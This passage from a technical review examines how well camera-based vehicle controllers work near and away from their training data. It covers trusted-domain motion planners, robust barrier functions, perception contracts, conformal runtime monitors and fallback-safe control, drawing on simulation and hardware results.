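Following the reference exactly required almost no unfamiliar headings. At any point on this ellipse, its direction differs by at most 3 degrees from that of a circle through the same point. The reference would therefore still have appeared well covered if the calculation of $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ had included heading, unless each degree was given a very large weight. Problems arise when the car deviates from the reference, because the data contain almost no images taken with the camera pointing slightly to the left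 or right.

Small deviations in heading are hard to avoid in this model. A command changes the car's velocity one step before its position, and the camera turns with the velocity, so an error in the position estimate rotates the next views before it moves the car off its path. A turn of 5 degrees shifts a building 50 metres away across the image about as much as a sideways move of more than 4 metres. Because the weighted average compares pixels, the turned view may resemble no training image, or resemble one from the wrong place. The resulting errors pushed the car off the reference and eventually out of the region of covered positions.

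The test on stored positions could not have revealed this problem, because Dean and Recht set the heading at each grid point to that of a car driving round the circle. They describe this as a best-case evaluation, and it produced small errors within the ring. Taking training images at nine headings in every place, from 20 degrees left to 20 degrees right in steps of 5, would have filled much of the gap, but it would have required nine times as many images.

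The car followed the same ellipse when SLAM replaced the weighted average, probably for two reasons. SLAM calculates the camera's position and direction together from landmarks, so it can use a turned view as long as enough known landmarks remain visible. It also adds each new image to its map, so the car's recent views become reference data for the next estimate, even without true position labels.

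The distance to the original training images is a poor guide to SLAM's accuracy, because the set of images it relies on grows during the drive. SLAM still depends on coverage, though, because it needs the current view to overlap with something already in its map. Its errors were large where a wall or a statue blocked the car's view. Dean and Recht's grid test also suited SLAM well, since they scanned the grid in columns and so took most images close to the previous one. In their 2019 work, Dean and colleagues had deliberately left out the ability to extend the map, to isolate the effect of the training data.

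### Limits of the simulations

The simulated drone and car follow the same equations of motion. Dean and Recht call this a hovercraft model, because the vehicle can accelerate in any direction without turning first. The model leaves out tyres, the steering mechanism and the tilt of the body, and it sets no limit on acceleration. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as the coefficients suggest, the car rounds its training circles at 43 to 53 kilometres per hour, with a sideways acceleration of 0.8 to 0.9 times gravity. That is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. A real car might therefore skid and fail to follow these circles even with perfect perception, which cannot happen in the simulation.

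The unchanging rendered scene helps isolate the effect of position and heading, but the results do not show how well the methods work in changing weather or traffic.

The experiments also did not verify the theorem in the same paper. The theorem assumes random sampling, but the drone and the car collected their images on circles, and they collected far fewer images than the proof requires. The success with $a = 1.9$ shows that the method can work with much less data than the proof requires, and the two failures show what can happen outside the region the data covers. Single runs do not show how often either outcome would occur.

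### Tests on real vehicles

Dean and Recht published their code in the repository *certainty equiv perception control*, with the commands needed to collect the images and repeat the drone and car experiments in CARLA. Evidence from real vehicles is less direct. The abstract of a talk by Dean (2020) mentions an implementation on a one-tenth-scale self-driving car but gives no results. The project page *Robust Perception-Based Control* describes a related method for imperfect measurements that ran on a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera. Neither page compares paths at different distances from the training data.

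The closest parallel with real flights comes from Miao, Yuceel and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting in FalconGym 2.0*. They built photorealistic simulations of flying arenas from short videos and trained aircraft in them to fly through gates using a camera. For comparison, they adapted two earlier systems and trained them on a single track. In simulation, a fixed-wing aircraft with either system passed every gate on that track. On a new track with fixed gates, one system passed no gates and the other passed half. On a track with a moving gate, neither passed any. After retraining on the new fixed track, both passed every gate there.

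The recovery after retraining suggests that the systems were capable of flying the track and that the gap was in their training data. When Miao and colleagues removed all the gates from the simulation, one of the systems kept flying the route from its training, so it had apparently learned to navigate by the background.

Their own system first marks which pixels belong to a gate and then steers by the resulting outline. They trained it on short tracks of two gates, and one version used 300,000 layouts sampled evenly from the possible arrangements. In simulation it passed every gate on three longer tracks that it had never encountered. The training had covered the local arrangements that make up these tracks, so they may have been close to the training data in the positions of the next two gates relative to the aircraft, though not in the layout of the whole track.

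Miao and colleagues got more accurate flights by collecting more training data where the system flew worst than by spreading the data evenly. To find those weak spots, they divided the possible two-gate layouts into about 20,000 cells and measured how badly the system flew in each. On the three fixed-wing tracks, this approach reduced the average distance from the centre of the gate from between 33 and 47 centimetres to between 15 and 21. The result suggests that harder situations need denser data, which a single coverage distance does not capture.

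Miao and colleagues then flew a real 280-gram quadrotor that had learned to recognise gates only in simulation. It succeeded at 69 of 70 gates in 30 trials. In ten of those trials, the drone only had to follow a moving gate sideways, so it flew through 59 of the other 60 gates. They attribute failures in the hardware tests mainly to the perception system, which sometimes misidentified a ladder in the background as a gate, and to the control loop, which ran only eight times a second.

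These flights show that perception trained on rendered images can steer a real drone, at least in a small indoor arena at low speed. They don't replicate Dean and Recht's experiment. The drone's training images came from a reconstruction of the arena where it flew, so the background was familiar. Miao and colleagues did not measure nearest-point distances or test the mathematical condition. They also did not fly the two earlier systems on the real drone, so the sharp drop on unfamiliar tracks was seen only in simulation.

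## How is the condition applied to nonlinear vehicles and motion planning?

The guarantee that Dean and colleagues proved in 2019 relies on a single number, $G$, for how far perception errors can push the vehicle. Such a number exists for a linear system because an error has the same effect whatever the vehicle's position or speed. In a real car, the effect depends on speed. A car pointing two degrees off course drifts sideways twice as fast at 20 metres per second as at 10. The theorem also takes the reference trajectory as given, although engineers would often prefer to have a computer find one that meets the safety condition.

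Later work addresses both problems with a tube, a region around a planned path that contains every state the vehicle could reach while following it. A planner generates candidate paths and accepts a path only if its whole tube stays inside the trusted domain and clear of obstacles.

### A trusted domain for a learned motion model

Knuth and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a planner of this kind in 2021. The learned part of their system is the motion model, which predicts the next state from the current state and command. There is no camera, and the controller knows the true state at every step. The error bound still has the same form as the one for perception:

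$$\varepsilon = L\,b + e$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the prediction error can change, $b$ is the covering radius of the training data in the trusted domain, and $e$ is the largest error on those data. In a one-dimensional example, $L$ is 0.19, $b$ is 0.36 and $e$ is 0.12, so every prediction in the domain is within 0.19 of the true next state.

The trusted domain, as described earlier, is everything within a distance $r$ of selected training points. It is not enough for the planned states to lie inside this domain, because the vehicle may end up $\varepsilon$ away from them. The planner therefore requires each planned state and command to lie within $r - \varepsilon$ of a training point, which is possible only if $r$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. But a larger $r$ can also mean a larger $\varepsilon$, since the covering radius may be as large as $r$. In that worst case $\varepsilon$ equals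 $Lr + e$, so $L$ has to be below 1 and

$$r > \frac{e}{1 - L}$$

The factor $1 - L$ arises for the same reason as $1 - SG$ in the linear guarantee. For example, with $L = 0.2$ and $e = 0.1$, $r$ must exceed 0.125. If the engineer chooses $r = 0.3$, the prediction error is at most 0.16, so the plan must stay within 0.14 of the training points.

An error of $\varepsilon$ at every step could still add up to a large deviation over a long path. To prevent this, the controller uses the vehicle's actual state to solve for the command that, according to the learned model, would take the vehicle to the next planned state in one step. The model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, so the vehicle lands within $\varepsilon$ of that state, and the next command corrects for the remaining deviation. The tube therefore has radius $\varepsilon$ however long the path is. The method needs at least as many independent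 commands as state variables. A robot arm with velocity control at every joint meets this requirement, but an ordinary car does not, because no command moves it directly sideways.

The planner is a version of the rapidly exploring random tree, which tries random commands from states already in the tree and adds the results as new branches until one reaches the goal. Knuth and colleagues' version discards a branch if it goes too far from the training points, if the one-step correction might not exist, or if an obstacle lies within $\varepsilon$ of it.

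They compared this planner with one that skips the checks on distance and on the correction. On a test system with two state variables, the bound was 0.215, and the worst deviation with the checks was 0.199 over 70 pairs of start and goal states. With the unchecked planner, the largest deviation in each run averaged 8.7. For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and six commands, the corresponding averages were 0.003 with the checks and 10.6 without them. The unchecked average was only 4.3 when the quadrotor executed the planned commands without feedback, because corrections that rely on a wrong prediction can increase the deviation.

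The bound for the quadrotor, 0.134, was very loose. In an obstacle test with a simulated arm, it was nearly exact, with a worst deviation of 0.107 and a bound of 0.111. A safety margin reduced on the basis of the quadrotor results would therefore have been too small for the arm.

The guarantee depends on three estimated Lipschitz constants. Knuth and colleagues chose a method that has a 97.5 per cent probability of overestimating each constant, which gives a probability of about 93 per cent for all three. Every accepted plan is safe if all three estimates are valid, but no plan has a guarantee if any estimate is too low, so the remaining 7 per cent is not the share of runs that fail. These probabilities are exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples.

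### A learned inverse of the camera

In 2022, Chou and colleagues applied the trusted domain to vision. They assume that the equations of motion are known up to a small disturbance, and they learn the perception map. The camera turns a state into an image, so they describe the map as a learned inverse of the camera. For the car, the map returns only position and heading, and the separate estimator, called an observer, supplies the speed. The observer keeps a running estimate of the full state, which it advances with the motion model and then shifts towards the map's output.

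A more conventional observer would predict the next image and compare it with the real one. For the car's camera, which records colour and depth at 48 by 48 pixels, it would have to predict 9,216 numbers. Certifying the observer would also require the derivatives of a deep network. With the learned inverse, the observer compares only three numbers, and the engineer can certify it with standard optimisation software.

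The planner needs a limit on the perception error for places the car has not yet visited. Chou and colleagues offer three. The simplest is one constant for the whole domain, which works well if the error is similar everywhere but is too cautious if it is large in a few places. Another uses the distance to the data along the planned path. If $x^*$ is the planned state, $x_i$ a training state with error $e_i$, $L_p$ the Lipschitz constant of the error and $q$ the largest distance from the plan to the edge of the tube, the error is at most

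$$L_p\,q + \min_i \big( L_p \lVert x^* - x_i \rVert + e_i \big)$$

This is the local error bound from 2019, with the distance to the training point split into the vehicle's distance from the plan and the plan's distance from the data. The remaining option is $L_p$ times the covering radius, plus the largest training error inside the tube. This bound suits wide tubes because it has no term proportional to $q$, but a single large gap in the training data, anywhere in the domain, raises it everywhere.

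Chou and colleagues used the last bound for the car. They estimated $L_p$ at 0.024. With their covering radius of 0.69, the gaps between training images therefore add only 0.017 to the worst training error in the tube. As with the motion model, these constants are statistical estimates, so the bound holds only with high probability.

### Contraction and the tracking tube

Chou and colleagues use contraction theory to calculate the tube. If two copies of the car follow the same plan from slightly different starting states, and the controller shrinks the distance between them at a rate of at least $\lambda$, the system is contracting. This distance can be weighted, for example to count heading more than position, and the weights can vary from state to state, as long as the engineer can find weights for which the distance always shrinks. Contraction holds for any plan within a known region,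 so a planner can calculate the tube for a path it has just generated.

Disturbances work against the contraction. If they push the copies apart at a rate of up to $w$, the distance $d$ between them satisfies

$$\dot d \le -\lambda d + w$$

where $\dot d$ is its rate of change. With $\lambda = 2.5$ per second and $w = 0.5$ per second, the distance settles at 0.2 or less.

A car that steers by camera has two such distances, $d_c$ from the planned state to the true state and $d_e$ from the true state to the estimate:

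$$\dot d_c \le -\lambda_c d_c + K d_e + w_c, \qquad \dot d_e \le -\lambda_e d_e + c\,E + w_e$$

$E$ is the bound on the perception error, and $c$ converts it into the observer's distance. Both $w_c$ and $w_e$ cover the disturbance to the motion, and $w_e$ also includes camera noise. $K$ measures how much harm the controller can do by acting on a wrong estimate. Because many different commands make the car converge to its plan, Chou and colleagues compare the command for the estimated state with the closest of these, rather than with the controller's command for the true state. This gives a smaller $K$ and a narrower tube.

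The planner solves the two inequalities forward in time along each path, starting from the largest possible initial errors. For the car, $K$ is 3.28 and $\lambda_c$ is 2.5, so a lasting estimation distance of 0.1 can add about 0.13 to the tracking distance. The ratio $K/\lambda_c$ thus has much the same role as $G$.

If $E$ depends on the width of the tube, as in the bound with $q$, the guarantee has the same circular dependence as in the linear case. For the tube to stay bounded on an endless path, the amplifications around the loop must again multiply to less than 1. Chou and colleagues do not need this condition because every plan is finite. The planner rejects a path if the tube reaches the edge of the domain, but a short path may end before a growing tube gets that far.

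These worst-case tubes can be wide. Given the published constants for the car, the assumed disturbance of 0.05 alone could eventually widen the tube to about one unit on either side of the plan along its longest axis, even with perfect perception.

### What the planner accepts

The trusted domain is the set of states where the training images cover the visible part of the state, the controller contracts and the observer converges. For the car, the images cover an area 13.5 units long and 5 wide and headings up to 60 degrees to either side. They place no limit on speed, but the controller and observer work only at speeds between 2 and 5. A path can therefore fail the check because of its speed, even if the images cover all its positions and headings.

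The planner also builds a random tree. After each random command, it calculates the new stretch of tube and keeps the branch only if three conditions hold:

1. Both distances stay below the limits for which the engineer estimated $K$.
2. The tube around the plan stays in the regions valid for perception and control, and clear of obstacles.
3. Every estimate that the observer could produce from a state in the tube lies where the controller and observer work.

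The last check is necessary because the controller acts on the estimate, which can be outside the domain even when the car is inside it. The search ends when the whole tube fits inside the goal region. It ran before the vehicle moved and took an average of 2.5 minutes for the car and 6 minutes for the quadrotor.

Chou and colleagues compared this planner with two simpler ones. One calculated the same kind of tube but skipped the trusted-domain checks, and the other assumed perfect state estimates when it calculated its tube. The comparison used 150 pairs of start and goal states for each vehicle. The car had four state variables and drove among five obstacles whose positions changed from run to run. The quadrotor had six state variables and flew in a vertical plane among fixed obstacles. Every vehicle steered with the same controller and observer.

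| Planner | Car: runs outside the tracking tube | Car: final error ÷ initial error | Quadrotor: runs outside the tracking tube | Quadrotor: final error ÷ initial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 0 of 150 | 0.18 | 0 of 150 | 0.15 |
| No trusted-domain checks | 90 of 150 | 17.5 | 61 of 150 | 39.3 |
| Perfect estimates assumed | 60 of 150 | 1.5 | 142 of 150 | 40.6 |

A vehicle can leave the tube without crashing. Chou and colleagues show examples of both simpler planners causing crashes, but they do not report how many crashes occurred. Some extreme runs also raised the average errors. For the car without trusted-domain checks, the standard deviation was about 80, more than four times the average.

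In one of these crashes, the planned path left the region that the training images covered. The perception error rose, the observer's estimate diverged, and the controller followed that estimate away from the plan. The quadrotor's crashes had more than one cause, because its plans left the sampled area and also included turns too fast for the controller and observer. The comparison therefore shows the combined value of all the domain checks, but not how much of it is due to image coverage.

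The quadrotor's data was denser than the car's because its 140,000 images varied in only three quantities, equivalent to a grid of about 52 values per axis, while the car's images varied in eight. This may be why the simplest bound, a constant of 0.008, was enough for the quadrotor.

A planner that includes the perception error can also choose movements that improve the view. In another simulation, a robot arm had to estimate the orientation of a rubber duck in its gripper. It reached the required accuracy in all 100 trials with the full planner, in 79 without the trusted-domain checks, and in 7 when it held still. In one of the failures without the checks, the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck left the picture.

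All these results come from simulations in which the training data had no noise and the network received the obstacles' positions as an input. Chou and colleagues list these as limitations, since real images would need a separate allowance for the difference between simulation and reality.

### Safety margins without a planned path

A vehicle may also need protection when it has no fixed plan, for example because a person is steering it. Engineers can then use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The controller limits how fast $h$ can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero at the boundary.

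Suppose a car is approaching a wall at distance $h$, and the rule limits its speed to half of $h$ per second. At 2 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second. If the estimated distance may be wrong by 20 centimetres, the wall may be only 1.8 metres away, so the safe limit is 0.9 metres per second. With this lower limit, the car stops at an estimated distance of 20 centimetres, so the true distance cannot be below zero.

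*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to nonlinear vehicles. Its rule increases the margin in proportion to the possible perception error. Part of the increase also grows with the size of the command, because a command's effect can depend on the vehicle's state. For example, when a car's position is uncertain, turning the wheel hard is riskier than turning it gently.

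If the perception error is too large, no command may satisfy the rule. The theory therefore gives each state $x$ a tolerance $\bar\varepsilon(x)$, and the rule can always be satisfied if the perception error stays below it. Dean, Taylor and colleagues combine this tolerance with an error model similar to Dean and Recht's bound for weighted averages. The number $n(x)$ of training points within a distance $\gamma$ of the state then has to satisfy

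$$n(x) > \left( \frac{\sigma}{\bar\varepsilon(x) - L\gamma} \right)^2$$

where $L\gamma$ is the error from using data from nearby places and $\sigma$ is the scale of the label noise. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $L\gamma$ is 0.05, a state with a tolerance of 0.15 needs more than 25 nearby training points, and one with a tolerance of 0.10 needs more than 100. At a tolerance of 0.05, no amount of data is enough unless the engineer reduces $\gamma$. The formula thus indicates where to collect data, and it demands the most where control leaves least room for error. It applies to every state in the safe set, which can be far more than the surroundings of one path.

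The test vehicle was a simulated Segway filmed by a fixed camera. Dean, Taylor and colleagues trained the perception map on 800 images from a grid of positions and tilt angles. From the same starting state, the Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside with the robust controller's larger margin. The robust controller was designed for errors of at most 0.2, but the largest error during its run was 0.201, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

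The practical version of the controller also allows small, heavily penalized violations of the rule so that it can always issue a command. This keeps the vehicle under control when the error exceeds the tolerance, but weakens the guarantee.

### Perception contracts

The methods described so far derive the perception error from smoothness and distance to the training data. A perception contract instead describes the errors of an existing vision system directly. Earlier contracts gave the range of estimates possible for each true value, which is useful for checking a finished controller. A vehicle in operation has the estimate and needs the range of possible true values.

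In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network for that purpose. It takes the vehicle's state and the perceived position of an object, and produces an ellipsoid that should contain the object's true position. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position or are unnecessarily large. The engineer needs a set of estimates paired with true values, but doesn't need to know how the vision system works.

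In a test of the method, a real quadcopter had to land on a pad and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide, 10 long and 5 high. The vision system detected a printed marker on the pad. Most of its error came from a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. The quadcopter collected 5,000 measurements by flying paths with varied positions and speeds. During landing, it accepted a measurement only if the ellipsoid fitted inside the box. Otherwise, it flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, whereas a version that always accepted its first measurement failed in 9.

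Coverage returns here as a requirement on the calibration data. Sun and colleagues collected their data with the shortest camera delay, and the ellipsoid then missed the true position in 0.19 per cent of test measurements. As they increased the delay without retraining, the rate rose to 0.93, 2.05, 4.07 and finally 11.05 per cent. The delay was not an input to the contract, so the ellipsoids did not grow to allow for it. (The paper gives about 300 measurements per test, which does not fit the lowest rate, since one miss in 300 is already 0.33 per cent.)

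The accompanying theorem limits the share of misses for situations drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. In flight, the quadcopter uses the contract's output to choose its next position, so it may encounter situations in different proportions. The theorem also contains a term that grows with the number of network parameters. The network has about 11,000 parameters, more than twice the number of measurements. Unless the network's output changes very little when its parameters change, the formula gives no useful limit, and the evidence for the contract is its test results.

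### Verification with a generated camera image

An end-to-end controller has no position estimate that a contract could correct. Software that checks such a controller needs a formula for the image the camera would record at each state, but no one can write down that formula for a real scene. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, train a network to generate the image from the state.

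The software starts with a box of possible states and calculates bounds on the generated images, then on the controller's commands, then on the next states. After 20 steps, it reports that every starting state in the box meets the requirement, that every one violates it, or that the result is unknown. If the result is unknown, it divides the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes. The engineer needs the equations of motion, the controller's weights, and recorded images with their true states.

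Earlier image generators also used random inputs to vary their pictures. The software had to allow for every value of these inputs, which made the bounds very wide. Geng and colleagues leave them out. An earlier type of generator gave bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times as wide as theirs, depending on the task. They also train the generator to make the controller react as it would to the real picture, so pixels that do not affect the command matter less.

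One test used a car in CARLA that had to brake behind a stopped vehicle without hitting it or stopping too far away. Replacing recorded images with images from the generator changed the car's motion by an average of 4.45 per cent of the range of its state variables, compared with less than 1 per cent in three simpler control tasks. In the braking test, the recorded image at each step was the stored frame whose distance to the stopped vehicle was closest to the car's current distance, so the comparison could not test the generator's accuracy between stored frames.

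The proof covers the car with the generated camera. To extend it to the real camera, an engineer would need to bound the largest difference between the controller's commands for real and generated images at every state in the calculated boxes. Geng and colleagues report average differences. They sampled the training states evenly over the state space, which helps, but a bound on the largest difference would again depend on how far a state can be from the nearest training state and how quickly the difference can change over that distance. The generator also produces one image per state, so a proof based on dry-road images does not cover the same road in the rain.

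## How can a vehicle check during operation that it is still near its training data?

A vehicle can't directly calculate its distance from the nearest training state because it doesn't know its own true state. The estimated state is a poor substitute because it can be close to the training data when the true state is not. In Dean and Recht's failed drone flight, the estimates stayed close to the training ring while the drone itself left it. A monitor that measured distance from the estimated position would probably not have raised an alarm until the view resembled none of the training images and the map returned the centre of the ring.

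A runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the vehicle can still rely on its learned model, therefore needs other information, which can come from the current image, features that a network extracts from it, or an independent sensor. A satellite receiver makes it easy to calculate how far the vehicle is from the training positions, but it can't detect that it has started to rain. Dean and Recht's weighted count could serve as a monitor, since it compares the current image with the training images and doesn't need the vehicle's position.

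### A nearest-neighbour monitor

The simplest monitor of this kind works in four steps:

1. Before the vehicle operates, an engineer runs every training image through an encoder, a function that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, and stores the results.
2. During operation, the same encoder processes each new camera image, and the monitor finds the stored example closest to it.
3. The monitor compares this distance with a threshold.
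4. If the distance is larger, the vehicle responds, for example by slowing down or switching to another controller.

With $\phi$ for the encoder, $z$ for the current image and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ for the training images, the monitor raises an alarm when

$$\min_{1 \le i \le N} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z_i) \rVert > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. The choice of encoder is a choice of metric, with the difficulties that any metric brings. Sun and Song (2025), in *Latent Policy Barrier*, use the square of this distance for robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. Their encoder is the one inside the arm's own controller, so the monitor compares the same features that the commands depend on. In a simulated task where one arm hands a hammer to another, the distance rose above the threshold when the arms missed the hand-over. The distance did register the failure, but an alarm at that moment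 would have been too late to prevent it.

Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, compare the statistical distribution of a whole set of images with that of the training data, whereas nearest-neighbour monitors judge one image at a time. This could detect gradual changes, such as a car trained in cities moving to the countryside, even if no single image looks strange. They cut individual objects out of driving images, sorted them into 23 classes, and report that a network's accuracy on a class was related to the statistical distance between that class's training and test images. Accuracy was lowest for barriers (76 per cent), which vary widely in appearance and had a large distance. But the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so the study did not test a real change of conditions. The method was also too slow to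 run in real time, and they did not set an alarm threshold.

A monitor can also ignore the training data and check how the robot behaves. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that detect when a robot arm behaves inconsistently or deviates from the expected progress of a task. A similar monitor for the lane-keeping car would compare successive position estimates, since a car can't move two metres sideways in a hundredth of a second. This check would catch sudden jumps but miss an error that grows slowly.

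### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

If the distance threshold is too low, the vehicle often stops unnecessarily, and if it is too high, the monitor misses failures. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from held-out examples and limits one of these two error rates, without assuming that the distances follow a particular distribution.

Suppose a drone makes 19 flights after training, and its perception works well on all of them. For each flight, the engineer records the largest distance that the monitor measured. If the next flight takes place under the same conditions, its largest distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of exceeding the second largest of the 19 recorded distances. If the engineer sets the threshold at that second-largest distance, the monitor raises a false alarm on at most 10 per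 cent of such flights.

In general, for $N$ recorded distances and an allowed error rate $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest distance, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the engineer wants at most 1 per cent false alarms from 19 flights, $k$ is 20 and no such threshold exists. That rate requires at least 99 flights.

The calculation uses one distance per flight because a low error rate per image can still be intolerable. At 20 images per second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate per image means one false alarm per second on average.

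In conformal prediction, "coverage" means how often a prediction set contains the true value, not how densely training data fills a region. A method can have 95 per cent coverage in this sense with data from a single street, as long as the car stays on that street.

The promised rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 100 calibration examples and a 95 per cent target, a single calibration has a 43.6 per cent chance of giving a true rate below the target. Using the second-largest score as the threshold instead of the fifth-largest lowers this chance to 3.7 per cent. For a monitor calibrated on good flights, this higher threshold would make the false-alarm rate more likely to stay below the limit, but the monitor would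 also miss more failures.

A more basic limitation is that good flights provide no information about failures. The threshold in the example limits false alarms, but perception might fail at half that distance in a direction that none of the 19 flights explored. The threshold therefore can't replace the validity radius. The engineer needs examples of failures to limit how many the check misses.

### Calibrating on failures

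In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) show simulated flights to a person, who stops each flight if it becomes unsafe. Their monitor stores the last state of every stopped flight and raises an alarm when the current state is close to one of them. This reverses the usual test, which raises an alarm when the current state is far from good data.

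To set the threshold, the method calculates the distance from each stored failure to the nearest other failure and takes the $k$-th smallest. With 25 failures and an allowed miss rate of 20 per cent, this is the 21st smallest. The method uses every failure both as a stored example and for calibration, which helps when failures are rare. With only 25 failures, however, it can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 26, or about 4 per cent.

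The guarantee covers a whole flight, although the monitor checks every step. The monitor misses a failure only if it raises no alarm at any step, including the last. The last state of a failed flight comes from the same distribution as the stored failures, so the chance that it lies outside the threshold distance from all of them is at most 20 per cent. However, the guarantee still holds if the alarm comes only at the last step. If the person stops flights only when the drone hits something, an alarm at the moment of impact counts as a success. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest stopping flights early or marking a state several steps before the failure.

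An alarm based only on closeness to failures can also go off where safe flights pass nearby. A refined version uses the squared distance to the nearest failure minus the squared distance to the nearest safe state, and calibrates this difference in the same way.

Feldman and colleagues tested this version on a simulated quadcopter whose controller did not know where the obstacles were. Without the monitor, the quadcopter collided in 52 per cent of flights. With 25 stored failures and an allowed miss rate of 20 per cent, ending each flight at the first alarm reduced collisions to 4 per cent of 50 new flights. The guarantee allows collisions in about 10 per cent of flights, which is 20 per cent of the original 52 per cent. The monitor used the drone's full nine-variable state and no camera.

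They then repeated the calibration 20 times and compared three monitors on 500 test flights each time. The refined version gave the fewest false alarms at a given miss rate. A monitor that used only the distance to safe states performed poorly because new flights often started far from any recorded safe flight, and it raised alarms on them even though many were safe.

Feldman and colleagues compared four image encoders on simulated flights in which a network flew a quadcopter through a gate using a camera and some motion data. They shrank each image to 50 by 50 pixels, and a person watched videos of 200 flights and marked 45 as unsafe. The average miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit for every encoder, but the false-alarm rates, which they plot without listing values, differed. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most, and a nonlinear version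 of it performed best. CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text, came next. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, did worst, presumably because it had too little training data.

The guarantee requires that the encoder learn nothing from the stored failures, so Feldman and colleagues trained their encoders only on safe flights.

### When operation differs from calibration

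These guarantees assume that the new flight and the calibration flights are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new controller, route or season can break this assumption.

Huang and colleagues measured how badly this can affect a conformal guarantee. They calculated reachable sets, regions that should contain a system's whole trajectory, like the motion planners' tubes, for a simulated linear system with five state variables and no camera. They calibrated each method on 100 trajectories, with a target of containing at least 95 per cent of new ones. Two comparison methods calibrated the sets directly on the recorded states, while Huang and colleagues' own method calibrated the errors of a model that predicts the motion from the starting state and the commands.

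| Test conditions | Calibrated on distance to the predicted region | Calibrated on a box around recorded states | Calibrated on prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 98.2% | 97.7% | 100.0% |
| Starts at the corners of the starting region | 62.1% | 73.8% | 99.98% |
| Different controller | 97.0% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Corner start and constant extreme command | 66.7% | 11.3% | 100.0% |

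In the last test, the trajectories ran along the edge of the predicted region, where the calibration trajectories had rarely been, so even small disturbances could push them out of sets with narrow margins. The method based on prediction error kept its coverage because the disturbances had the same distribution under every controller and the model was accurate. However, its final set had about six times the volume of the others.

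A vision monitor calibrated on one controller's flights has the same problem when another controller takes the vehicle elsewhere, though the experiment does not show how often such a monitor would fail. Calibrating on perception error would help less than calibrating on prediction error did in the experiment, because perception error itself depends on where the vehicle goes. The perception contract for the landing quadcopter lost accuracy in a similar way when the camera delay increased.

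### Why an alarm needs a safe manoeuvre

An alarm prevents an accident only if the vehicle can then reach safety using the information it can still rely on. In Feldman and colleagues' simulation, a flight that ended at an alarm counted as safe, but a real drone would still be in the air. If the alarm comes while the drone is above a busy road, landing is dangerous, and hovering requires the position estimate, which the drone can no longer rely on.

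Slowing down is often useful, because it leaves more time to react and reduces the vehicle's lag behind its reference. But it doesn't make the camera's estimates more accurate, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. Switching to another sensor works better if that sensor measures what the vehicle needs and doesn't fail under the same conditions. A second camera pointing the same way may do no better in low sun.

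*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that plans an escape as part of normal control. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. At every step, the controller makes both a normal plan and a fallback plan. The normal plan pursues the task using the camera's estimates, while the fallback plan uses only sensors that keep working when vision fails.

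The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, a region where the vehicle can stay safe without vision. For a drone, this could be the set of states in which it has landed in a field. The plan must reach this set despite any allowed wind and any perception error within a stated tolerance. Both plans begin with the same command, so carrying out that command keeps the fallback available. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle follows the rest of the fallback plan it has already calculated. Otherwise, it makes two new plans.

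In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road two metres wide while staying inside a limited area. It could land safely on either side. The fallback-safe controller slowed down and kept the near side within reach until it found a fallback plan that ended on the far side, then flew across. A simpler controller flew normally and looked for a landing plan only after vision failed, when it could no longer avoid landing on the road. In another simulation, vision failed during a landing. A controller that assumed perception would always work crashed, while the fallback-safe controller aborted and flew away.

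These drone simulations used a perfect monitor. Sinha and colleagues tested a realistic one on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, used a camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. In a demonstration without the monitor, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

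The monitor used an autoencoder trained on the same clear-weather images. Such a network reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so its reconstruction error can serve as an alarm score. To set the threshold, Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 runs in varied weather. For each run in which the network's error exceeded the tolerance of 1.3 metres or 7 degrees, they noted the alarm score when this first happened. If $n$ runs contain such a fault and the engineer chooses a risk level $\delta$, the chance of missing a fault is at most

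$$\delta + \frac{1}{n+1} + \mathrm{TV}$$

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the faults in operation differ from those in calibration. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap, in which case the bound is useless. Sinha and colleagues made this term zero by using the same controller and the same mix of weather for calibration and testing. The monitor could handle rain, which was absent from the perception network's training data, only because its calibration runs had included rain. An engineer can't usually calculate this term for conditions that nobody has sampled.

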